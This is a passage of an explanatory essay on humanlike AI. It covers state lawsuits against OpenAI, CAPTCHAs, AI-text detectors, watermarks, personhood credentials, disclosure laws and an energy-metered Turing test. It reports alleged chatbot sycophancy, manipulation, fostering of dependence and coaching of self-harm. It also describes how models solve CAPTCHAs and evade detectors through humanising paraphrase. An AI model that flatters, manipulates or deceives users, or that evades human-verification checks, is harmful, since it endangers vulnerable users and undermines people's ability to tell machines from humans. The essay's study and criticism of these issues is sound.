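The most serious allegations concern users who came to harm. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore not independent findings. Florida had already sued in June, and Texas followed on 23 October.

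The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe. They say ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Some of their complaints have nothing to do with ChatGPT seeming human, such as those about poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that hacked into other companies.

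Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, summarises how ChatGPT's humanlike manner is said to have led to harm: OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, users came to trust it, and it then reinforced their delusions or coached them to hurt themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents or friends. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat the flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

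In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Texas alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself "as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust and keep them engaged (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026).

Private plaintiffs had made a similar argument earlier. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes suits on behalf of teenagers and adults that called GPT-4o "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. In the 2026 three-party games, judges took GPT-4o for the human only 21% of the time when it had no persona.

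The states still have to prove their claims. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, is financing the Texas attorney general's US Senate campaign, which is a reason to read the Texas petition with care. But interest in the subject goes well beyond Texas. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, seeking information about sycophancy, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and its treatment of minors and the elderly, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

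OpenAI responds that ChatGPT has protections that many other AI products lack. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists parental controls, reminders to take a break and special safeguards for younger users. The company also wants industry-wide rules. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, and that all the incidents in the suits may date from before then. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

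The August changes could matter a good deal if they work, but Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, says some of the new protections don't work as intended. It has urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. The group's Laura Zimmerman also doubts that OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. If it doesn't, the usage figures would be unreliable.

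Even if those figures are accurate, they do little to rebut the states' claims. If 95 teenagers in 100 spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. The suits are about people like those five. The nine in ten may also include teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework and confide in it at night.

### Would it help to know that it is a machine?

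If every message from an AI carried a label that nobody could remove, the Zurich researchers' invented rape victim would have persuaded few people, and Rubio's impersonator would have needed another method. The label would do much less for someone with an AI companion or a teenager who opens ChatGPT, because they already know they are using an AI.

People can trust a machine and grow attached to it without mistaking it for a person, and ELIZA is the oldest evidence of this. Communications of the ACM recounts that some users asked to be left alone with ELIZA for private consultations, although its replies were so predictable that it failed the Turing Test. A better test for telling machines from people would therefore not have protected these users by itself. Disclosure laws and identity checks may help against fraud, but they would not be enough to prevent this kind of attachment either.

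People who know they are talking to a machine can still be mistaken about it in other ways. A user may understand that ChatGPT is software but believe that it cares about them, or that it has discovered something about them that their family refuses to see. Texas's complaint about false emotions concerns this kind of error, which Turing's game does not test for.

Some critics would say that these harms have a common cause, which is missed when they are treated separately. They would argue that companies build machines to seem like people, and that the qualities that let a machine deceive a stranger also make a lonely person attached to it and a troubled one willing to believe it. Gary Marcus comes close to this position when he says that people tell language models their most private details because they have "a kind of relationship" with them. Jones and Bergen put the uses on a single scale,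 from chats with strangers to substitutes for friends and romantic partners.

Few people would confide in a chatbot that wrote in impersonal, bureaucratic language, but the qualities called "humanlike" don't always occur together. The states complain that ChatGPT is too agreeable, whereas some judges took ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. The flattery that may keep a vulnerable user talking would probably count against a machine in a Turing test, and a developer could make a chatbot less convincing as a human without making it less flattering.

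Bad medical advice is dangerous even from a machine that sounds like a machine, but people may be more willing to follow it when it sounds sympathetic. Researchers could measure the effect of manner by giving one group a warm version of a model and another group a plain version of the same model for several months, then comparing how dependent the users became and how often they acted on its mistakes. A third version, friendly but willing to disagree, would help separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

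## Proving who is human without a conversation

A website can't question every visitor for five minutes, and the three-party experiments suggest it would learn little if it did. Engineers and lawmakers have turned to other kinds of evidence, such as how a visitor solves a puzzle, patterns in writing, or a certificate from someone who has checked that the visitor is a person. This evidence concerns who or what is acting, not how intelligent they are. For example, a blind person may fail a picture puzzle because they can't see it.

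### Puzzles for people

CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that ask website visitors to read warped letters or pick out traffic lights. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A good CAPTCHA is one that nearly everyone can solve and no program can. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* that people often call the CAPTCHA a "reverse Turing Test", because the judge is a machine.

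Few puzzles have stayed easy for people and hard for software for long. When software learned to read distorted text, designers distorted it further, until people struggled too. United Nations University cites research in which people failed 8.66% of text puzzles on the first attempt, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered. Websites moved on to street photographs and then to small logic games. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that people solved 93.3% of a varied set of modern puzzles and that every AI model tested was far behind. Nine months later, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models solved some puzzles of this kind every time and a harder logic game 80–90% of the time.

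Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle that depend on things like motion, memory and precise dragging. People solved nearly all of them, while AI agents succeeded less than 10% of the time on the first attempt. However, the researchers kept only the types that were difficult for models in trials, which partly explains the low scores for models of that generation. The scores don't show how long the new puzzles will remain difficult for AI.

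A defence also has to be almost perfect, because a program that solves a puzzle 45% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them on an uncluttered page. For eight of the types, the researchers then accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it also looked like a person's. Claude's score on those eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45%.

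Many websites already rely on this difference. According to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, several current services show no puzzle and instead examine the visitor's device, network address and movements around the page. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested the principle by giving 97 people and three AI models 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology. People and models scored about equally well on 13 of the tasks. Using only the scores on those 13, a classifier ranked a random person as more human than a random model run 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. That rose to 88% when the classifier used data on how they had done the tasks, such as whether they changed strategy after a loss.

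Most of the researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in this result, but they also tried to undermine it. On three of the tasks, a model trained on millions of human choices was classified as human in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary models. Developers can train models against any habit that gives them away. But training a model to copy particular human habits didn't carry over well to other tasks, so a website that keeps changing its tasks may keep detecting machines for a while.

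Checks meant to stop bots also burden people. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) reports that CAPTCHAs cause problems for users with visual impairments or colour blindness, and that people who failed once often left the page. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that one of Google's most common CAPTCHAs had "an immense cost and no security". Checks without a puzzle are easier on most visitors, but someone who uses a screen reader, or shares a network address with many other people, may look suspicious and never find out why.

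### Detecting a machine's prose

AI-text detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine writing, often after training on labelled examples of both. In early 2024, Lebrun and colleagues called these tools "completely unusable" for catching AI-written answers to questionnaires. People identified the author correctly 76% of the time, which was still not accurate enough to protect the data.

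The best detectors have improved a lot since then. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Pangram, a commercial one, had the highest average accuracy at 98%, followed by GPTZero at 91%. Originality.ai was good at catching machine text but also mislabeled more human writing as machine-written.

False accusations are easiest to count in text that people wrote before capable language models existed, because every flag must be a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low error rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its less confident verdicts and "mixed" labels as flags.

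*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, on 1.77 million English web pages from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 5,278 pages (0.3%) were flagged by both, close to the 5,422 expected by chance if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Requiring both detectors to flag a page therefore removes many errors. The figures also imply that at least one detector, used alone at those settings, wrongly flagged about 5% or more of the pages.

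Even 0.3% can be a lot. Suppose that someone runs both detectors on 100,000 pages, and that the pair catches 80% of the pages that a machine wrote (an assumed figure). How far to trust a flag then depends on how common machine writing is:

| Machine-written pages | Machine pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Flags that accuse a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 297 | 27% |
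| 100 | 80 | 300 | 79% |

The detectors are equally accurate in all three rows. But when machine text is rare, there are so many human pages that even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. A teacher who thinks that "99.7% of human pages pass" means "a flagged page is 99.7% likely to be AI" could be badly wrong.

Repeated checks increase the risk of a false accusation. At the same 0.3% rate, a student who submits 40 honest essays has an 11% chance of being falsely accused at least once, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent, because some detectors often flag formulaic human writing, as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns. The same few students might therefore be accused repeatedly while most are never accused.

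*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) rates Pangram much less favorably, reporting high false-positive rates even though its makers had trained it to avoid them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI text. An essay from 2019 is human by any definition, but people may disagree about a letter that someone drafted and a chatbot tidied up. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) examines this problem using articles by human authors. A detector can't be right about such a text until its users decide whether they object to any AI help or only to AI doing most of the writing.

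Detectors also miss machine text that someone has reworded. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), GPTZero caught 82% of one model's text after ordinary paraphrasing, but only 52% after paraphrasing meant to make it sound human. Most detectors in that test needed a minimum amount of text, so they would be little help with a single chat message.

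### Marks that operators add

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system's operator adds to its output. In one method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured half. In 200 words by a human, about 100 should come from that half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above chance, so the text almost certainly has the watermark. In a 20-word message, a count of 14 is the same share but weak evidence, because a human writer would reach it about once in 17 messages.

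A provenance record is a signed note that a camera or program attaches to a file. It gives the file's origin and sometimes its editing history.

Both methods work only on AI systems whose operators cooperate. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can alter AI output to avoid detection, and that users of some openly available models can leave the watermark out. A missing mark is therefore little evidence that a person produced something, though a valid mark is good evidence that a machine did. Marks also would not expose a network of AI-run accounts that only repost what people have written.

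Asking AI agents to identify themselves has the same limit. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) mentions Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets agents sign their requests to websites. This would help a shop that wants to admit its customers' AI assistants, but a fraudster has no reason to have an agent sign its requests.

### A certificate of personhood

Adler and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, propose that people prove they are human instead of leaving websites to catch machines. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that would work as follows:

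1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, using evidence from the physical world. This could be a passport or a visit in person.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then issues one, which the person keeps on a phone or computer.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a "zero-knowledge proof". This is a calculation that convinces the website that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
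4. The website can also recognise the person by a pseudonym that works only on that site. It can refuse a second account, or keep out someone it has banned, without learning who the person is.
5. The credential expires or requires a fresh check from time to time, which limits the use of stolen and sold credentials.

The issuer never learns where people use their credentials. Two websites can't use the credential to tell that they have the same visitor, even if they and the issuer pool their records. All this assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography, which depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve.

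Each issuer would give a person only one credential, but there would be several issuers. If a website accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one account per credential, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 3,334 people. This would make mass deception much harder but do little to stop a single person from deceiving others. The Zurich researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit could have passed the check because they were human, though it would have limited the number of their accounts.

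The proof does not show who is typing afterwards. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI, but argue that one such profile does less harm than hundreds. They would also let people vouch openly for AI assistants that act for them. Adam Winchell, who proposed a version of the imitation game that counts energy use, argues that a human-only internet is not feasible.

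The proposal could shut people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it hard to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues answer that instead of government papers, an issuer could use biometrics or have people who know the applicant vouch for them. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on the user's side of the idea, describes a system based on iris patterns. But replacing government papers can create a new privacy problem. Some governments have restricted Worldcoin, a private proof-of-personhood project, over its data collection.

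Others worry about free speech. People may not believe that a credential is anonymous, especially if their government issues it, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Supporters reply that a credential reveals far less than the identity card scans some websites now demand, and that people could choose among issuers. This is persuasive where people have that choice, but a dissident would not have it in a country that blocks every other issuer. Websites could also still track people as they do now, such as through their browsers.

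Adler and colleagues also suggest making credentials optional, at least for basic services, but this might not last. They expect trustworthy AI agents to get verified, after which people will suspect agents that aren't. Human users could face the same suspicion. Once most people on a forum have a credential, readers may assume that anyone without one is a bot, making the optional check compulsory in practice.

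The last worry is the power that credentials could give issuers and platforms. An issuer could create fake credentials for its own use, and a large platform that wrongly banned someone could make the ban very hard to escape. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open software and several competing issuers. More issuers would give people more choice, but would also let each person hold more credentials, which would weaken the limit on fake accounts. Their paper leaves testing particular designs to later research, so the case for credentials is still mostly an argument about how they should work.

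### A duty to say so

Lawmakers have tried the simplest solution, requiring AI companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (European Commission, *Article 50*).

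The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that July amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not this date. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, with exceptions such as routine editing. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

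The Commission wants a narrow reading of the "obvious" exception. The conversation experiments support this, since many observant people took GPT-4.5 for the human.

The United States has no equivalent national law. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states with disclosure rules for chatbots. A newer group of laws covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All require reminders that the companion is not human. Five states, including New York and Colorado, require them every three hours for all users, while California and three others require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every hour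 for minors and every three hours for adults.

California's companion chatbot law has applied since 1 January 2026 and lets people sue if a violation injures them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day under its own law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The laws in Oregon and Washington start on 1 January 2027, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares them with California's.

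A reminder every three hours is not very demanding. If the three hours are counted within a single conversation, a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night will never see one. Most of the laws also exempt virtual assistants and customer service bots. Companion users mostly know they are talking to software anyway, so the laws' requirement to refer suicidal users to crisis services may matter more than the reminders.

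Disclosure rules have the same weakness as watermarks, because fraudsters will ignore them. They also leave a gap when a person passes on an AI's words. The EU's duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI applies only when the AI itself communicates with them. A separate duty to label deepfakes and some published text doesn't cover private, non-professional use. Someone with a valid personhood credential could therefore paste a chatbot's words into every message to a friend. The credential wouldn't show who had written them, and Article 50 wouldn't require anyone to disclose it.

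## Energy use, and the proposal to count it in the test

A person and a machine can send the same message, but they use different amounts of energy to produce it. In *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025), Adam Winchell proposes showing those amounts to the judge in the imitation game. Winchell works at Google but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He is motivated partly by concern about how much electricity and water AI uses and how this affects people's bills.

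### Electricity, water and household bills

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or roughly 3% of the world's electricity. These totals include ordinary computing such as email and video streaming, but consumption at data centres focused on AI is growing faster than the rest, and rose by 50% in 2025.

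In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Epoch AI, a research group, updated July 2026), Ostrovsky puts AI's share of American electricity at a few percent, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. The power needs of AI data centres have roughly doubled every year so far, and if that continues, AI's share won't stay small for long.

Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 and its water consumption by 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that the company's water projects replenished about 78% as much fresh water as it consumed. Those projects do little for a dry town with a data centre if they replenish water in another river basin.

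Water estimates vary mainly because data centres use water in two ways. They evaporate some to cool their servers, and the power plants that supply them use more. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives 17 to 19 billion gallons a year for direct use in the United States, and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for electricity in 2023. A Harvard study of 472 large American data centres, described in Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), estimates about 300 billion litres a year, roughly three-quarters of it for electricity. That is about 20 billion gallons for cooling and 59 billion for electricity. The cooling figures are close, but the electricity figures differ by a factor of more than three, and the smaller number of data centres in the Harvard study may explain only part of this difference.

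These amounts are small for a whole country, but Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) stress in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* that they can matter a great deal locally. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of data centre construction since 2022 has been in places already short of water.

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. A new data centre can raise prices if the local utility has to build power plants and lines for it, but it can lower them by spreading the cost of existing equipment over more sales. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that growing demand was associated with lower average retail prices at the state level. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

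The case that data centres raise bills is much stronger in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions to reserve generating capacity for future years, and bases the amount it buys on forecast demand. Sherman (2026), in *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the grid's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres.

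Capacity is only one part of the cost of electricity, though. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the monitor's figures for all of PJM's wholesale costs in 2026 up to August. Data centres accounted for about $5.1 billion of the $56.7 billion total, or 9%.

Customers are also paying for data centres that nobody has built yet, because the auctions depend on forecasts. Ostrovsky notes that some industry observers blame those forecasts for the price increases. Texas has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast.

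### What one answer costs

The energy a chatbot uses to answer one question is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A widely repeated early estimate was about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. The new figure was lower partly because models and chips had improved and partly because the earlier estimate had assumed unrealistically long texts.

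Company figures are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not give a method. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomes the number but complains that it leaves out a lot. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

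Google published the most detailed account of energy use per prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the computers hosting them 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, gives 0.10 Wh.

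"Median" has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts by energy. A few very long requests therefore hardly affect the figure, even if they use a lot of electricity. Google says that nobody has independently verified the estimate and that it will change as Google's models and users change.

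Estimates of water use depend heavily on what researchers include. Google reports 0.26 millilitres per prompt, which covers only cooling. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a typical answer from its chatbot, over 170 times as much, but it was assessing its model's whole life cycle. In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton similarly criticises the companies' energy and emissions figures for using different boundaries, workloads and units.

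Longer tasks use far more energy. When Oviedo and colleagues modelled queries 15 times longer than usual, median energy use rose to 3.91 Wh per query. If one query in ten were that long and the rest used 0.31 Wh, the average would more than double, to 0.67 Wh. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh also excludes training. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 model took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. Companies use several times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. Spreading the energy used in development over all the answers gives about 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. At that rate, an average American household would need to send more than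 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

If a billion people each sent a chatbot ten messages a day, at 0.6 Wh per message, they would use 2.2 TWh a year, less than half a percent of what data centres used in 2025. Most of the demand must come from heavier AI tasks, model development and ordinary computing. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total demand keeps rising because people use AI more often and for harder tasks.

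### A judge with an energy meter

Winchell thinks that machines have already passed the Turing Test, and that a new version should make people consider how much energy an answer takes as well as how good it is. In his "energy efficient imitation game", an interrogator, like the judge in Turing's game, questions a liar and a truthteller who sit together in another room. An intermediary carries the questions, so the interrogator learns only what each player answered and how much energy the answer took.

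The truthteller must tell the truth, while the liar can say anything and wins by being mistaken for the truthteller. In the sample exchange, the judge asks X about the length of their hair, and X, who is the liar, replies, "I am bald." At the end, the judge must say whether X or Y is the liar. Winchell then gives the liar's part to a machine, as Turing did, and asks how the energy readings would affect the judge's decision.

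The readings come from an imaginary device called a psychoergometer, which he named after the Greek words for mind, work and measure. It measures the energy use of both people and machines in the same unit. He doesn't give the judge any rule for interpreting the readings, such as whether a low number should count for or against a player.

Winchell kept the form of a game so that ordinary people could follow it. More rigorous energy-based measures of intelligence already existed, and he almost didn't write the essay because the matter seemed settled to him, as someone with some mathematical training. He changed his mind when he found that many of his friends, including some with no background in mathematics or computer science, had read Turing's paper and felt able to argue about it.

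Decisions about AI's energy use affect everyone, which is a good reason to write an essay instead of a proof. But that doesn't mean ordinary people would be good judges in this game. Very few people know how much energy it takes to write a joke, though most have some idea of how a bored teenager types.

### Why energy?

The argument for measuring energy starts with a task that a judge could set in the original game. Winchell imagines asking a player to find the pixel with the colour code F54927 in a large image, presented as a grid of values, in under five seconds. A machine can do this easily, but a person can't do it in time. A patient person could find the pixel eventually, so the task tests whether the player is efficient enough to meet the deadline, rather than whether the player is able to find the pixel at all.

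However, judges can't always measure time. Someone reading an old social media post can't tell how long it took to write. Winchell therefore chooses energy as a more general measure of efficiency, because of a law of physics called Landauer's principle.

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing information necessarily uses energy. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives the minimum for erasing one bit as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) cautions that Landauer's original formula applies to a simple case. The limit also applies only to erasing information, not to every possible kind of computation, although real computers erase bits constantly.

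Landauer's limit is far too low to help a judge. Ostrovsky says that a chatbot performs roughly 100 trillion calculations to answer a message. Even if each calculation erased 100 bits, the minimum energy for the whole answer would be about 0.00003 joules. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is 864 joules, or about 30 million times as much. The principle supports the claim that answering takes energy, but the amount depends almost entirely on how chips and brains work. It gives no reason to expect energy readings to distinguish people from machines.

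Winchell has a second argument, which doesn't depend on physics. Everything people post online is a stream of zeros and ones, and if a human and a machine send the same stream, nobody can tell them apart by looking at it. A person could even copy out a machine's answer by hand. To distinguish the two, we need to know how each message was produced, and the energy used to produce it would provide that information.

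The first part of this is true, and it explains why websites look at mouse movements as well as the answers to their puzzles. But it isn't a reason to choose energy in particular, because typing rhythm or a camera pointed at the keyboard would also be evidence of how a message was produced. Energy also has the same weakness as text, since a person and a machine could use the same number of joules. And people and machines seldom write the same text unless it is very short, so detectors can often work without this kind of evidence.

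The copying example is also a problem for the meter. If the meter measures only the person at the keyboard, it will give a normal human reading for words that a machine composed. To detect the copying, it would have to include the machine's energy, so whoever set it up would already need to know about the machine.

### A brain against a chatbot

Suppose a game lasts five minutes and each witness answers eight messages. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in that time it uses 6,000 joules, or 1.7 Wh. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the machine's eight answers use 1.9 Wh, slightly more than the human brain.

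The result changes if we count the energy used by the whole body instead of the brain alone. *The cost of computation* (2019) estimates that the brain uses 10% to 20% of the calories a person consumes, so a 20-watt brain needs a body that runs on 100 to 200 watts. The table uses the lower figure.

| What counts for the human | What counts for the machine | Human | Machine | Who uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
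| Brain | AI chips in the most efficient data centres | 1.7 Wh | 0.8 Wh | Machine |
| Brain | Everything needed to serve the answers | 1.7 Wh | 1.9 Wh | Human |
| Brain | Answers plus a share of development | 1.7 Wh | 4.8 Wh | Human |
| Whole body | Everything needed to serve the answers | 8.3 Wh | 1.9 Wh | Machine |
| Whole body | Answers plus a share of development | 8.3 Wh | 4.8 Wh | Machine |
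| Whole body | Eight long reasoning answers | 8.3 Wh | 31 Wh | Human |

The machine's figures come from different companies and models, none of which was playing the imitation game, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The differences that change the winner are much larger. Counting the human's whole body instead of only the brain multiplies the human's energy use by five, and including development more than doubles the machine's.

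It isn't obvious which comparison is fair. A brain can't answer questions without a heart and lungs, just as an AI chip can't without a host computer and a cooling system. That favours counting the whole body. But the body would use most of its energy to stay alive even if nobody asked the person a question. So would the brain, which uses nearly as much energy at rest as in hard thought. If we count only the extra energy used to answer the questions, the human's total is close to zero and the human wins easily.

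Winchell says the energy used for an answer includes the energy used to maintain the knowledge behind it. For example, a machine that has to remember a coin toss for a year should use a two-bit memory rather than a four-bit one, which uses more energy. By the same reasoning, it seems we should count a share of the energy used to train the machine, and then also a share of the energy used to educate the person. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Spreading that over the next 60 years raises the brain's energy use for the five-minute game from 1.7 to 2.2 Wh, which is enough to reverse the narrow result in the table's second row. If we also include the machine's training, the human again uses less energy.

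Google doesn't count the energy used by the user's own device, but a human witness needs one to take part. A laptop drawing 30 watts would use 2.5 Wh in five minutes, more than either the brain or the machine's eight ordinary answers.

The psychoergometer reports everything in the same unit, but someone still has to make these choices. Before it can give a reading, they have to decide what to count as part of the human and what to count as part of the machine, and that decision can determine which looks more efficient.

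### What the meter could catch

The case for counting energy is stronger if the judge uses the readings to tell which witness is human, rather than to compare efficiency. A brain's power use barely changes, so a person's reading would depend mostly on how long they took to answer, while a machine's would depend on how much text it processed and produced. For example, a judge could ask both witnesses to count silently to 60 and then type "done". The human brain would use about 1,200 joules in that minute. A machine could wait and type the word using much less, so the judge could identify it even if both witnesses typed exactly the same thing.

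A machine designed with the meter in mind could waste energy by running pointless calculations at 20 watts while it waited, much as Turing's machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Any machine that uses less energy than a person could easily do this, but one that needs more couldn't hide the excess.

The meter could therefore reliably identify only inefficient machines, which are becoming less common, at least for short conversations. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If so, eight answers would have taken about 63 Wh in May 2024, far more than even a 200-watt body uses in five minutes. By May 2025 they took 1.9 Wh, so a machine could have matched the energy use of a whole human body by wasting a little energy.

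Winchell has "no doubt" that artificial general intelligence will eventually match human efficiency on most tasks, and he considers his game essential until it does. Some machines may have already matched human efficiency at chatting before his essay appeared. But eight long answers from a model that reasons at length, at 3.91 Wh each, would use more energy than a 200-watt human body, so a judge with an energy meter might still identify a machine that has to reason at length to seem human.

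The proposal depends on a working meter, and Winchell says that psychoergometers don't exist and would be impractical on a large scale if they did. Measuring the machine's energy use would also be difficult. A data centre answers many people's questions on the same chips at the same time, so it has no separate supply of electricity for each conversation. Google got its figures by adding up energy over a day or more and dividing by the number of prompts. That gives a reasonable average, but it wouldn't show a judge how much energy witness X had just used on a single reply.

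The machine's operator would also have to let somebody measure its energy use. A fraudster could refuse, or report a false figure in the human range.

Winchell suggests that a "pseudo-psychoergometer", which would measure only part of the energy, might allow an approximate version of the game, something like a CAPTCHA. He leaves its design for a future essay. The device would have to measure a part that a machine couldn't easily imitate, and the table shows how misleading it could be to measure the wrong part.

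### A human-only internet

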